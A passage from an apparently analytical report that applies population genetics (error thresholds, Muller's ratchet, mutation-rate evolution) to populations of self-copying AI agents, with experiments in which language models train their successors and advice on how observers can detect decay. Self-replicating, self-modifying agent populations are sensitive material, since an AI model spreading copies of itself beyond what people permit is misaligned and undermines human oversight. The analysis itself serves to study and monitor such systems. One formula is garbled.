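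The single-peak model is also unrealistic because, as *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (2005) notes, it contains no lethal mutations. If every error were lethal, damaged copies could not reproduce and so could never displace the best sequence. There would then be no error threshold at any mutation rate, though the population could still die out.

Many errors have no effect on fitness, and these neutral mutations raise the limit. If 70 percent of errors are neutral, only 30 percent count towards u, and the limit in the example rises from 6,900 sites to 23,000. Bull and colleagues cite a study which found, partly for this reason, that early RNA organisms could have had much longer genomes than researchers had thought. But if many of an inferior competitor's errors are neutral, the limit falls, because the competitor loses fewer offspring to errors and displaces the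 best sequence at a lower mutation rate.

Losing the best sequence is different from extinction. The error threshold depends on how well the best sequence reproduces compared with the others, while extinction depends on whether anything in the population replaces itself. Suppose the best sequence leaves 3 offspring and all others leave 1.5. When Q falls below 0.5, the best sequence disappears, but the population keeps growing by half each generation. If the numbers are 1.8 and 0.9 instead, the best sequence has the same twofold advantage, but the population dies out once Q falls below 0.56, before it reaches the error threshold of 0.5.

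### Lethal mutagenesis

Lethal mutagenesis is the use of drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate until the virus dies out. Many of these drugs resemble the building blocks of RNA, so the virus incorporates them into its genome and misreads them the next time it copies itself. RNA viruses are suitable targets because some already make about one error each time they copy their genome.

There is good laboratory evidence that extra mutations can eliminate viruses. *A Multi-Step Process of Viral Adaptation to a Mutagenic Nucleoside Analogue* (2010) reports that experiments with several viruses and drugs, in cell cultures and in living hosts, had amply confirmed this effect. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* (Hadj Hassine, Ben M'hadheb and Menéndez-Arias, 2022) reports that HIV lost its ability to infect cells after growing with drugs that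 only doubled its mutation frequency.

It is harder to show that approved drugs cure patients in this way. *Recent Advances in Molecular Mechanisms of Nucleoside Antivirals* (2023) explains that ribavirin, the earliest example, also acts on viruses by other routes, so it is hard to tell how much of its effect comes from mutations. Favipiravir causes three times as many mutations as ribavirin and is less toxic, but the kidneys remove it quickly. The review *West Nile virus unmasked* (2025) calls favipiravir and molnupiravir promising, although nobody had yet tested molnupiravir against that virus.

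Researchers disagree about whether these extinctions are error catastrophes. *Viral quasispecies* (2019) considers an extension of Eigen's threshold a likely mechanism. Bull and colleagues argue that this is the wrong mechanism, because an error catastrophe replaces one self-sustaining type with another. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* (2013) adds that this replacement can delay or prevent extinction, because the new type tolerates mutations better. Bull and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a virus is extinct when nothing in the population replaces itself, regardless of how much fitter its best type is than its second-best.

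In the simplest case, where harmful errors are lethal, a virus that leaves w successors per generation and makes an average of U harmful errors per copy dies out when w × e^(−U) falls below 1, which happens when U exceeds ln w. A virus with ten successors could tolerate 2.3 harmful errors per copy, and a typical RNA virus might reach that level if a drug doubled or tripled its error rate. This arithmetic fits HIV badly, because HIV makes about 0.1 errors per copy, and doubling that would eliminate only a virus with fewer than 1.22 successors. Either much of the damage doesn't show up in the measured mutation frequency, or the drugs also harm HIV in other ways.

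Viruses can evolve resistance to these drugs. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007) describes poliovirus that evolved to copy itself more accurately after exposure to ribavirin. A virus might also evolve a genome that tolerates more errors. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke modelled this in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* (2010) and found that it would be unlikely to raise the mutation rate needed for extinction by much.

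### The threshold for a weight file

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights, copied without a check at the assumed error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, has a U of 0.008. Suppose first that every error removes the model's whole advantage over its competitors. If that advantage is 1 percent, ln σ is 0.00995, which is slightly more than U, and the original persists with an equilibrium share of about 20 percent. If the advantage is 0.1 percent, ln σ is 0.001, and the original disappears. At this error rate, the largest file that selection can maintain is 1.2 terabytes with a 1 percent advantage and 125 gigabytes with a 0.1 percent advantage.

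The true threshold is probably less strict, because most flipped bits do little harm. The earlier estimate for a trillion 16-bit weights was 0.001 harmful errors per copy. At that rate, a model with a 1 percent advantage would keep a 90 percent share, and one with a 0.1 percent advantage would be almost exactly at the threshold.

A population that crosses the threshold loses only the advantage in question. If an error stops a model from working at all, the undamaged version has an enormous σ, and selection easily removes the broken copies. At a U of 0.008, only small advantages are at risk, and the loss of any one of them would be hard to notice. But a population could lose many of them one after another, as the next section discusses.

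A 256-bit checksum removes Eigen's limit on length, because its chance of missing an error, about 10⁻⁷⁷, does not depend on the file's length. Q no longer falls as L grows, so the condition σQ > 1 holds for any advantage above about 10⁻⁷⁷. As the advantage shrinks, chance fluctuations in a finite population would outweigh it long before copying errors did. With Q practically equal to 1, the equilibrium share is (σ − 1)/(σ − 1), or 100 percent.

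Longer files still take more time to copy, but checking and resending keep the copies accurate. At a U of 0.8, the rate implied by the Globus failures, 45 percent of transfers arrive intact, so a verified copy takes 2.2 attempts on average. A file ten times as long would need about 3,000 attempts if the program sent it in one piece. Programs avoid this by checking smaller pieces and resending only the damaged ones.

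Copying from a stored original prevents errors from building up, even without checksums. Wylie and Shakhnovich (2012), in *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations*, note that viruses and bacteria preserve no master copy of their genomes, so each generation copies the errors of the one before. If every agent instead copies its weights from the same intact file, then at a U of 0.8, 45 percent of the agents in every generation will be exact copies, whether or not they have any advantage. After a chain of ten copies without selection, each made from the one before, only about 0.03 percent would be exact. An analyst should therefore find out which file each new copy comes from, as well as how accurate the transfer is.

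### Where a threshold could return

The threshold applies again wherever an agent passes on something useful through an inexact channel. Selection can maintain an advantage through that channel only if the advantage exceeds 1/Q − 1, which follows from rearranging σQ > 1.

| What the copy inherits | Q | Smallest advantage that persists |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion 8-bit weights with a 256-bit checksum | 1 − 10⁻⁷⁷ | about 10⁻⁷⁷ |
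| The same weights, assumed error rate, no check | 0.992 | 0.8% |
| The same weights, Globus failure rate, no check | 0.45 | about 120% |
| The program that Hintze's model taught to its child | 0.69 | 45% |
| Ten facts in a summary that keeps each with probability 0.9 | 0.35 | about 190% |

(All rows assume that any error costs the whole advantage.)

Selection can maintain very few facts when agents pass them on through summaries. Suppose that an agent reproduces twice as fast if it knows every fact in a certain set, and that each summary keeps each fact with a probability of 0.9. The largest set that selection can maintain is ln 2 / −ln 0.9, or about 6.6 facts, so the set can contain at most six. This assumes that an agent cannot recover a lost fact. Looking the fact up again would be equivalent to a back mutation, an error that restores the original. Bull and colleagues show that with back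 mutation the best type never disappears completely. This makes little practical difference when back mutations are very rare, but an agent that can search its old files may recover lost facts often.

In Hintze's experiment, a language model taught its successor to recite a program. Of 16 copies, 11 were exact and 13 worked. The exact version would need a 45 percent advantage to persist among working variants. The lineage would survive more easily, since a parent needs only 1.23 children on average to leave one with a working program. As with viruses, the original text could disappear while the population continued to grow.

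### Survival of the flattest

A higher mutation rate can also change which of two fitness peaks a population occupies. A type with high fitness may be on a narrow peak, where almost any error is harmful, while a type with lower fitness is on a broad one, where most errors make little difference. The first type wins at low mutation rates, but at high rates it loses so many offspring to harmful errors that the second overtakes it, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest.

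Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population around a peak. Fitness falls away from the peak's height, f, in a bell-shaped curve of width b. A sequence can vary in d independent directions, and each copy moves a random distance in each of them, with a typical size of m. Selection narrows the cloud of variants around the peak and copying errors spread it again. When the two balance, the population grows in each generation by the factor

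λ = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = m²/b²

For small errors this is close to f × e^(−dm/2b). The penalty grows with the size of the errors relative to the width of the peak, and with the number of directions in which the genome can vary. The table below compares two made-up peaks with d = 10.

| Typical error m | Tall, narrow peak (f = 2, b = 1) | Low, broad peak (f = 1.5, b = 5) |
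|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.36 |

The broad peak takes over when m exceeds about 0.07.

The first experiments used Avida, a program in which small self-copying computer programs compete and evolve. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005) describes how Claus Wilke and colleagues bred pairs of digital organisms from common ancestors, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The low-rate organisms were fitter, but the high-rate organisms were more robust to mutation and won when the pairs competed at high enough mutation rates. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* found the same reversal in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. A fast-growing population beat a slower, more robust one under normal conditions but lost to it when the researchers added drugs that raise the mutation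 rate.

The effect also occurs in neural networks if copying is inexact. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), networks reproduced with a high mutation rate. Lethal mutations became rarer and neutral or slightly harmful ones more common, which suggests that the population had moved to a flatter region of the fitness landscape. In Avida the researchers set the mutation rate, but these networks had to learn to copy their own inherited information, and their mutations were mistakes in that copying. Both experiments show what inexact copying does to digital replicators, so they give no reason to expect the same effect in agents that copy their files exactly.

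With exact copying, m is zero and the penalty vanishes for a peak of any width. A tall peak then beats a lower one even if a single changed bit would ruin the agents on it, because no copy carries that change. Harris proves a related result for AIs that design their successors. If fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only ever clones itself, average fitness converges on the highest value that any design can reach. If each AI instead has only a fixed chance, η, of leaving an offspring at least as fit as itself, the guaranteed long-run growth is only η times the best reachable fitness, because the lineage risks failure in every generation, while a locked line does so only once.

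A population that has always copied itself exactly has therefore had no pressure from copying errors to become robust. If its copying later became inexact, its growth could fall more than that of a population with a history of errors. In the table, raising m from 0 to 0.1 cuts growth by 39 percent on the narrow peak and by 10 percent on the broad one.

The prediction fails for changes that agents make on purpose, because the formula assumes that a change and its reverse are equally likely. Harris considers this assumption reasonable for DNA but not for self-designing AIs, whose changes run one way, and does not expect their populations to settle into a steady state. A narrow peak can still put an agent that often rewrites itself at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how often its revisions damage something it needs.

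## Checking whether damage builds up as in Muller's ratchet

A population can lose small advantages even when its mutation rate is below the error threshold. In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out that chance occasionally removes the least damaged members of a finite asexual population, and that these losses add up because the population cannot undo them. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet because a ratchet turns only one way. To check for it in a population of agents, an analyst needs to know the population size N, the number of harmful errors per copy U, the reduction in fitness s from each error, and whether anyone can restore an undamaged version.

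### Muller's argument and Haigh's formula

Asexual offspring inherit every error their parent carries. Suppose a population is sorted into classes by the number of harmful errors. The best class, the one with the fewest, may have only a handful of members. In some generation they may all fail to reproduce, or all their offspring may have new errors. The class is then lost, which is one click of the ratchet, and the next-best class takes its place until it is lost in the same way. Lively (2024) explains in *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* that new errors soon refill the most damaged class if it dies out by chance, but only a rare reversal of an earlier error could refill the best class.

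John Haigh turned this argument into a model in 1978, which Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007) set out in *How often does the ratchet click?* Each of the N members of a new generation gets a parent at random, and a parent with k errors has a chance proportional to (1 − s)^k. The offspring inherits the k errors and adds new ones, U on average. In a very large population the number of errors per member settles into a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events. If its mean is m, selection lowers the mean to m(1 − s) and new errors raise it by U. The two balance when m = U/s. Since a share e^(−m) of a Poisson distribution has no errors at all, the best class has

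n₀ = N × e^(−U/s)

members. The table gives three cases with N = 10,000 and s = 0.02.

| U | Average errors per member | Best class, n₀ | n₀ × s | Generations between clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 821 | 16 | about a million or more |
| 0.1 | 5 | 67 | 1.3 | a few hundred |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.009 | about 100 or fewer |

In the last row the population is too small to keep an undamaged class.

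Nobody has found an exact formula for the time between clicks. Haigh fitted an approximate one to simulations, 4n₀ + 7 ln(U/s) + 2/s − 20, which gives about 360 generations for a U of 0.1 and 98 for a U of 0.2. Both figures are rough because their best classes fall outside the range of 1 to 25 members for which Haigh found the relation. The formula does well within that range. For 100,000 members and a U of 0.2, n₀ is about 5 and the formula predicts a click every 114 generations. In the simulation that Lively reports, the ratchet clicked four times in 400 generations.

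The first row uses a later formula from Neher and Shraiman's *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2012). They found that the ratchet's speed depends on n₀ × s. Clicks are frequent when this product is near 1 or below, and become exponentially rarer as it rises. The ratchet at a U of 0.1 is therefore slow only compared with a U of 0.2, while a U of 0.05 practically stops it.

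Each click eventually lowers the whole population's fitness by 2 percent. At one click per 100 generations, average fitness would halve in about 3,400 generations.

### Mutational meltdown

Haigh's model keeps the population at a constant size, which is unrealistic if its members reproduce less and less. Lynch, Burger and colleagues (1993), in *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations*, let the size change. If each adult leaves R offspring and fewer than 1 in R survive, the population shrinks. The class with the fewest errors shrinks with it, so the ratchet clicks faster, survival drops further and the population dies out. Lynch and colleagues call this feedback between mutations and drift a mutational meltdown. If each error cuts survival by 2 percent, the meltdown starts after about 34 clicks with two offspring per adult and after about 114 with ten.

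A larger population offers little protection when U is high. With one harmful mutation per offspring, each reducing fitness by 2.5 percent, raising the population from 32 to 2,048 lengthened survival in the simulations by only about half. When U is below 0.1, survival time grows roughly in proportion to population size.

Errors that reduce fitness slightly or moderately do the most damage in the long run. Lynch and colleagues found that, except in very small populations with high mutation rates, extinction comes soonest when each error reduces fitness by about 10 percent or less. Selection quickly removes errors that are much more harmful, and lethal ones cannot accumulate. In a weight file, the errors that could drive a ratchet are therefore flipped bits that slightly weaken the model's reasoning.

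### How recombination and back mutation stop it

Sexual reproduction can restore the class with the fewest harmful mutations after it has been lost. If one parent carries error A and the other carries error B, and each error has an even chance of passing on, a quarter of the offspring inherit neither. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models a population of 1,000 plants with 1.1 harmful mutations per generation. A recombination rate of 6 percent was enough to restore the least-mutated class within one generation. Without recombination, the population lost its least-mutated class every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on how harmful each mutation was and which formula was used.

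Bacteria reproduce asexually but can take up DNA from their surroundings, and *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* finds that this can also save them from the ratchet. DNA from dead cells is the closest thing in nature to a backup because, as long as it lasts, it can supply a version of a gene that no living cell still has.

Back mutation is usually too rare to stop the ratchet. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* notes, however, that it becomes more common as damage builds up, because there are more errors to reverse, and can eventually halt the ratchet. In a weight file it would be far too slow. At 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit, a population that made a million copies per generation would need about a billion generations to flip one particular bit back.

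### Evidence from clones and asexual species

In the longest experiment on mammals, Sayaka Wakayama, Teruhiko Wakayama and colleagues in Japan cloned a mouse, cloned the clone, and continued for two decades. They published the results in *Nature Communications* in March 2026, and Science Media Centre Spain's *Serial mice cloning cannot be sustained indefinitely* (2026) summarizes them. The share of reconstructed embryos that led to births rose from 7 to 15.5 percent by generation 26, then fell to 0.6 percent. The mice of generation 58 all died within a day. Each generation added about 70 single-letter mutations and 1.5 larger rearrangements of the DNA. Mice that reproduced by mating showed no such decline over more than 60 generations.

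Mating also repaired much of the damage. According to The Natural Historian's *When Genomes Fail*, late clones that mated with normal males had litters of two or three, compared with about ten for ordinary mice. When their offspring mated, litters rose to seven.

The experiment clearly shows that damage builds up along a chain of copies, but it is an imperfect test of Haigh's model. The model describes how a population of competitors loses its least-mutated class by chance, whereas these clones all came from one donor and their lines competed little. The clones also gained about three times as many single-letter mutations per generation as the mated mice (70 against 22), partly because cloning starts from body cells, which mutate faster than the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The lack of recombination therefore explains only part of the difference.

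Other asexual lineages show the same build-up. *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* (2026) reports that an all-female whiptail lizard accumulates protein-changing mutations faster than its sexual parent species. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* (2026) recounts that *Salmonella* lines that could not exchange genes accumulated harmful mutations in the laboratory, and some lost the ability to make certain amino acids. The same paper notes that *E. coli* in nature generally keeps this ability, so a lineage without sex does not always decay.

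The theory also predicts some extinctions that have not happened. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* (2008) found that the Amazon molly, an all-female fish, should already have died out under many plausible assumptions about how often mutations occur and how much harm they do. Mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, have their own DNA and mostly pass from one parent in small numbers, yet they have lasted about a billion years. Lynch and colleagues suggest that they survive because they are so sensitive to damage that selection removes each error before it can spread. Haigh's formula is therefore more reliable for identifying what speeds up or slows down the ratchet than for predicting when a lineage will die out.

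### Why the ratchet stops for copied files

Without error checking, a large model could be subject to Muller's ratchet. A trillion 16-bit weights sent at the Globus failure rate would pick up about 0.1 harmful errors per copy if only flips in the highest exponent bit did harm. If each error reduced reproduction by 2 percent, a population of 10,000 agents that copied one another would match the middle row of the table, with 67 undamaged members and a click every few hundred generations.

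A 256-bit checksum reduces U, the rate of harmful mutations per copy, to practically zero. Haigh's formula still applies, and it now gives the best class, the agents with the fewest harmful mutations, 10,000 × e⁰ members. That is the whole population, so the class can disappear only if every agent does. The predicted damage is therefore zero, and Muller's ratchet doesn't operate on verified copies.

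Keeping an archive also stops the ratchet, even if copying stays inexact. Muller's argument assumes that a population cannot recover its best class once it is lost, but anyone who has kept the original file can put an undamaged copy back. If each click cuts the reproduction rate by 2 percent, then after ten clicks a restored agent would reproduce 22 percent faster than the best of the others (1/0.98¹⁰). A few restored copies would probably spread by selection alone.

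An operator can also replace the whole population at regular intervals. In a large population that starts without errors, the average number after t generations follows from the solution that Etheridge and colleagues give for Haigh's model:

average errors = (U/s) × (1 − e^(−st))

With a U of 0.1, an s of 0.02 and a fresh start every ten generations, the average number of errors per copy never exceeds 0.9, and fitness stays within 2 percent of the original. Without fresh starts, fitness would settle about 10 percent below the original and fall a further 2 percent with each click of the ratchet.

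However, agents restored from an archived version lose any useful changes made since then, and an old version may no longer work with current tools. A late archive may already contain some of the damage, so an analyst should look for the oldest version that still runs.

### Lineages that never go back

Some lineages have neither safeguard because every generation differs from the last, either on purpose or because an experiment was designed that way, and nobody returns to an earlier version.

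Hintze followed three such lineages, using networks far smaller than any practical language model. As in the teaching experiment, each model output a memorized genome that contained the program for training the next model, and errors in that output were the mutations. At every step the children competed and the best one replaced the parent, even if it was worse, so the lineage could never keep a good ancestor. Each genome also carried some extra content.

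| Extra content | Did selection act on it? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| A short story, in comments that the program ignores | No | After 300 steps its meaning had moved away from the original, and two deletions had cut it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes |
| 100 facts, as questions with answers | No | After 300 steps 26 lines had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions |
| A controller that catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones | Yes | Its score rose from 47.5 percent to 100 percent in 107 steps |

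To measure how much the story's meaning had changed, Hintze used a language model to turn both versions into lists of numbers and compared their directions. The distance had reached 0.25, on a scale where 0 means identical meanings and about 1 means unrelated ones. If facts kept mutating at the same rate, half of the lines would have changed after about 690 steps.

Even the copying machinery decayed where selection did not protect it. In the controller's lineage, selection did not act on the resources needed to make a copy, and an early mutation doubled them. At step 97, another mutation damaged the code that varied the controller, leaving that code unable to produce three of its twelve letters. In the story's lineage, where selection did act on the resources needed per copy, they fell more than 20,000-fold.

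Hintze describes these losses as drift, which is more accurate than calling them a ratchet. Muller's ratchet requires errors that selection opposes too weakly, and selection did not oppose most changes to the story or the facts at all. Unselected content decays at the mutation rate whatever the population size, so a larger population would not have preserved it. In a separate experiment, which the next section describes, populations whose weights mutated at random did melt down. Hintze ran each lineage only once, so the rates are weak evidence about other models. The lack of protection for unselected content is a more general result, because population genetics predicts it for any inexact copier.

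### Forgetting under repeated fine-tuning

Practical models can degrade in a similar way when developers, or the agents themselves, fine-tune them repeatedly. Training a network on new material often weakens what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In 2023 Yun Luo and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 1 to 7 billion weights on a series of tasks and found that their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension declined. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training examples and then updates its weights on them. As the model learned more passages this way, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse.

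Forgetting resembles the ratchet in that each round of training starts from weights that previous rounds have already changed. But agents that train on the same material tend to forget the same things, so the loss has a common direction and belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. Unlike the ratchet, forgetting does not slow down when the population grows. It is also easier to reverse than a harmful mutation. Developers can reteach a lost skill if they still have suitable data, and they can reduce forgetting by mixing older material into each round. If all the changes are in an adapter, removing it restores the original model exactly.

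Progress on the selected task can hide the damage. Suppose that each revision raises an agent's rate of reproduction by 1 percent but also causes 0.2 harmful side effects on average, each costing 2 percent. Even if selection removed none of them, the agents would lose only 0.4 percent per generation and gain 0.6 percent overall. Average fitness would keep rising while the agents lost one older ability after another. (How often a single round of fine-tuning has such side effects is a question for a later section.)

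### What an observer would measure

If an agent's files no longer match the original checksums, the observer needs to give the agent and a preserved ancestor the same fixed set of tests, including tests of abilities that are not currently under selection. In a ratchet, the best score in the population falls in steps and does not recover. The average score falls later. Neher and Shraiman show that a loss in the best class takes roughly ln(U/s)/s generations to reach the rest of the population, where U is the rate of harmful mutations per genome per generation and s is the fitness lost to each one. If U is 0.1 and s is 0.02, the average would give little warning for about 80 generations.

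Detecting small losses takes long tests. Each agent must answer about 3,300 questions for the difference between scores of 80 and 78 percent to equal two standard errors. The highest score among many agents is also partly luck, so the observer should retest the top scorers on new questions before concluding that the best class has survived.

Tests of how well an agent does its ordinary work can miss damage to its ability to reproduce. The cloned mice lived about as long as other mice until the last generation, according to Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026), even though births had been declining for some 30 generations. The measurement for agents that corresponds to births is the share of attempted copies that work and can make working copies themselves.

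Comparing populations of different sizes helps identify the cause of a decline. If damage builds up much faster among 100 agents than among 10,000 that change in the same way, chance is removing the best agents, as in Muller's ratchet. A similar speed in both groups points to forgetting or the decay of unselected content. The comparison works best when U is well below 1. At one harmful error per copy, the simulations by Lynch and colleagues imply that a hundredfold larger population slows the ratchet by only about 40 percent, which an observer could easily mistake for no difference.

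## Judging whether copying will stay exact

The error threshold and Muller's ratchet don't affect copied files as long as something checks the copies. But a population might lose that check, or a population that copies badly might come to copy well. Most replicators inherit the machinery that copies them, so selection can change its accuracy. *E. coli* and humans both have elaborate machinery for preventing errors, yet both still make them. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* recounts that the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero, given that the vast majority of mutations are harmful. Biologists now have a partial answer, which also helps predict what will happen to the copy fidelity of AI agents.

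### Why selection lowers the mutation rate

Biologists call a gene variant that raises the mutation rate a mutator and one that lowers it an antimutator. Suppose that an asexual population contains two types that differ only in their number of harmful errors per copy, U for one and U′ for the other. Once new errors and selection are in balance within each type, their average fitnesses are e^(−U) and e^(−U′), so the second type has an advantage of

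s = e^(U − U′) − 1 ≈ U − U′

An antimutator that lowers the error rate from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore has an advantage of about 5 percent. The advantage doesn't depend on how harmful each error is, because a milder error does less harm per generation but stays in the lineage longer, and these effects cancel out.

Sex weakens this advantage because recombination separates the antimutator from the undamaged genes around it. In simulations by Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues (*Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*), an antimutator was 6.4 times as likely to take over an asexual population as a sexual one. Agents that copy their files whole are asexual in this sense, so the full advantage applies to them.

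The general form of this result is the reduction principle. *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* (2009) recounts that models in the 1970s repeatedly showed that only lower mutation rates could evolve in a population near equilibrium. Uri Liberman and Marcus Feldman published a general version for mutation in 1986. Their version assumes that the gene controlling the mutation rate has no other effect on fitness and changes the chances of all mutations in the same proportion. The principle may not apply if greater accuracy itself lowers fitness or if the population has recently entered a new environment.

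### Why organisms still make errors

Accurate copying takes time and energy, so a less accurate organism may reproduce faster. This trade-off is hard to demonstrate. According to Lafond and colleagues, the only well-supported examples come from RNA viruses. Variants of vesicular stomatitis virus with different copying enzymes showed a trade-off between accuracy and fitness, and HIV's copying enzyme is slower when it is more accurate.

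Checking a file takes little time. At an assumed speed of two gigabytes per second, a program needs about 17 minutes, or 0.04 percent of a month, to compute the hash of a trillion 16-bit weights. If each copy runs for a month and the check delays it by 17 minutes, checking is worthwhile when it prevents more than 0.0004 harmful errors per copy. The earlier estimate for such a model, 0.001, is above that threshold. In practice, the program can compute the hash while the file arrives, so there is hardly any delay.

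Exact copying is a greater disadvantage when a less precise copy needs fewer resources to run. Four copies with weights rounded to 4 bits fit into the memory that one copy with 16-bit weights needs. If memory limits the number of agents, the rounded version could spread even if each copy reproduced only half as fast. Later copies of the rounded file could still be exact.

The other obstacle to perfect copying in organisms is genetic drift. An antimutator's advantage can't exceed the harm still left to prevent, so each further improvement helps less than the last. In an asexual population of N members, drift outweighs selection when the advantage falls to about 1/N. According to the calculations in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, an antimutator's chance of spreading to the whole population then approaches 1/N, the same as for a variant with no effect.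 With 10,000 members, selection can easily halve a U of 0.01. Once U is 0.0001, even perfect copying would give an advantage of only 0.01 percent, too small for selection to act on reliably.

Random mutations probably damage the copying machinery more often than they improve it, since there are more ways to break a gene than to refine it. The mutation rate therefore settles above zero, at the point where selection can just offset this damage. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier.

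The drift barrier predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations, where drift is weaker. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) found this pattern, and also found lower rates in species with more protein-coding DNA, where more errors can do harm. The rate per letter is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in humans and 7.6 × 10⁻¹² in the single-celled *Tetrahymena*, according to Lafond and colleagues. The evidence is weaker within narrower groups. A comparison of 55 vertebrate species found the expected correlation, but an analysis published in 2026 found no independent effect of population size after accounting for generation time. It is also unclear whether the drift barrier explains differences among mammals, according to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*.

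The prediction that the error rate has a floor above zero fails for AI agents because it assumes that accuracy improves in small steps and decays through random mutation. An engineer who adds a 256-bit checksum reduces U from, say, 0.8 to about 10⁻⁷⁷ in one step. If the checksum also covers the copying program, random errors won't gradually degrade that program.

The 1/N limit can still be used to judge when selection can protect a check. For 50 kilobytes of text files, the earlier estimate of U was 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if every error were harmful, agents that skipped the check would have no noticeable disadvantage in a population below about 2.5 billion. If a software update removed the check, selection would not bring it back. The copies would still be nearly perfect, but only because the equipment happened to be reliable. An analyst therefore needs to know who maintains the copying software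 as well as what selection favours.

### When mutators spread

High mutation rates sometimes evolve anyway. In the long-term *E. coli* experiment that Lafond and colleagues describe, 3 of 12 populations evolved a mutation rate about 100 times the original within 8,500 generations. Over the next 40,000 generations, these three adapted faster than the six that kept the original rate.

*Mutation Rate Evolution* explains how this can happen even when selection does not favor a high mutation rate itself. A mutator may be the first to acquire a useful mutation. In an asexual population, its descendants inherit both the high rate and the useful mutation, so the high rate spreads along with the improvement it caused. This is called hitchhiking. Suppose one cell in a thousand is a mutator, with a mutation rate 100 times the normal one. Mutators then produce about 9 percent of all new mutations, so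 they have about a 9 percent chance of producing the next useful one.

A high mutation rate may not last. After about 25,000 generations, one of the *E. coli* populations acquired a mutator that raised its mutation rate 150-fold. Within another 10,000 generations, two separate antimutators had appeared, each roughly halving the rate. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that asexual populations evolved lower rates even when they lacked mismatch repair and could not regain it, so other parts of the copying machinery must have had room to improve. A high rate can also be fatal. Of 12 yeast populations that began with raised mutation rates, two died out within 2,900 generations.

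Unchecked copying is unlikely to spread among AI agents in this way. Random bit flips would have to help often enough to outweigh the damage they do, and an agent that can revise itself deliberately has a better source of improvements. The argument fits a tendency to make deliberate changes better. If a variant makes one extra change per copy, and each change raises its rate of reproduction by 2 percent on average, the tendency gains about 2 percent per generation. If each change instead lowers that rate by 2 percent on average, the tendency loses about 2 percent per generation. The reduction principle describes this second case, so it applies to accidental errors but not to deliberate changes that help on average.

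### Rates too low for long-term adaptation

Selection can also lower the mutation rate so far that a population adapts poorly later. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this in Avida, the program in which small self-copying programs compete. Populations of 3,600 digital organisms evolved for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates. The fittest final populations had about 4.6 mutations per copy.

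When the mutation rate itself could evolve, it ended far below 4.6 whether it started above or below that value. Populations that started at 10 mutations per copy passed through the best rate on their way down. Their final fitness was typically about seven billion times lower than that of populations fixed at the best rate. (Such ratios are possible because each new task that an organism learns doubles its speed.)

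Mutations do harm immediately, but their benefits take time to appear. In all 50 direct contests between organisms that never mutated and otherwise identical ones with 4.6 mutations per copy, the mutating organisms went extinct within 40 generations.

Clune and colleagues traced the problem to valleys in the fitness landscape, where a population has to pass through worse designs to reach a better one. When valleys were absent or narrow, the mutation rate evolved to nearly the best level. When they were wide, it fell far below that level, and each reduction made useful mutations rarer. But in a simpler landscape with a moderately wide valley, organisms with a mutation rate of zero displaced those with the best rate in only 2 of 250 trials, each lasting 300 generations in a constant environment. Mutation rates still fell in longer runs, where the environment changed every 300 generations and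 each change gave variants with lower rates another chance to spread.

A population of agents could likewise end up copying itself perfectly while its surroundings change. Unlike the digital organisms, it might still adapt by deliberately modifying itself, so a zero mutation rate would not necessarily end its evolution.

### Selection for accurate copying in neural networks

Hintze watched copy fidelity evolve in a population of small language models. As in the single lineages, each model reproduced by emitting a genome whose program trained the next model. The ancestor had about 27,000 weights and was a deliberately poor copier. Only 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Hintze also added 48 short lines to its genome that together set the network's size and how it trained. A mutation in one of these lines could change the model slightly without breaking the program.

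Each generation had room for 100 models. Every model had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations, from which it paid for its own training, and each offspring cost one trillion of the remainder:

number of offspring = (40 − training cost) / 1, rounded down

Training the ancestor took 15.6 trillion operations, which left enough operations for 24 offspring. Hintze pooled the offspring of all the models and drew the next generation at random. Offspring that did not work took up places but could not reproduce, and nothing else in the setup rewarded accurate copying.

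In 16 generations, average copy fidelity rose from 5.5 to 92 percent. If errors are independent, U fell from 2.9 to 0.08. Each model left an average of about 20 exact copies, up from about 1. Two mutations account for the change.

| Generation | Effect of the mutation | Training cost (trillion operations) | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the ancestor) | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
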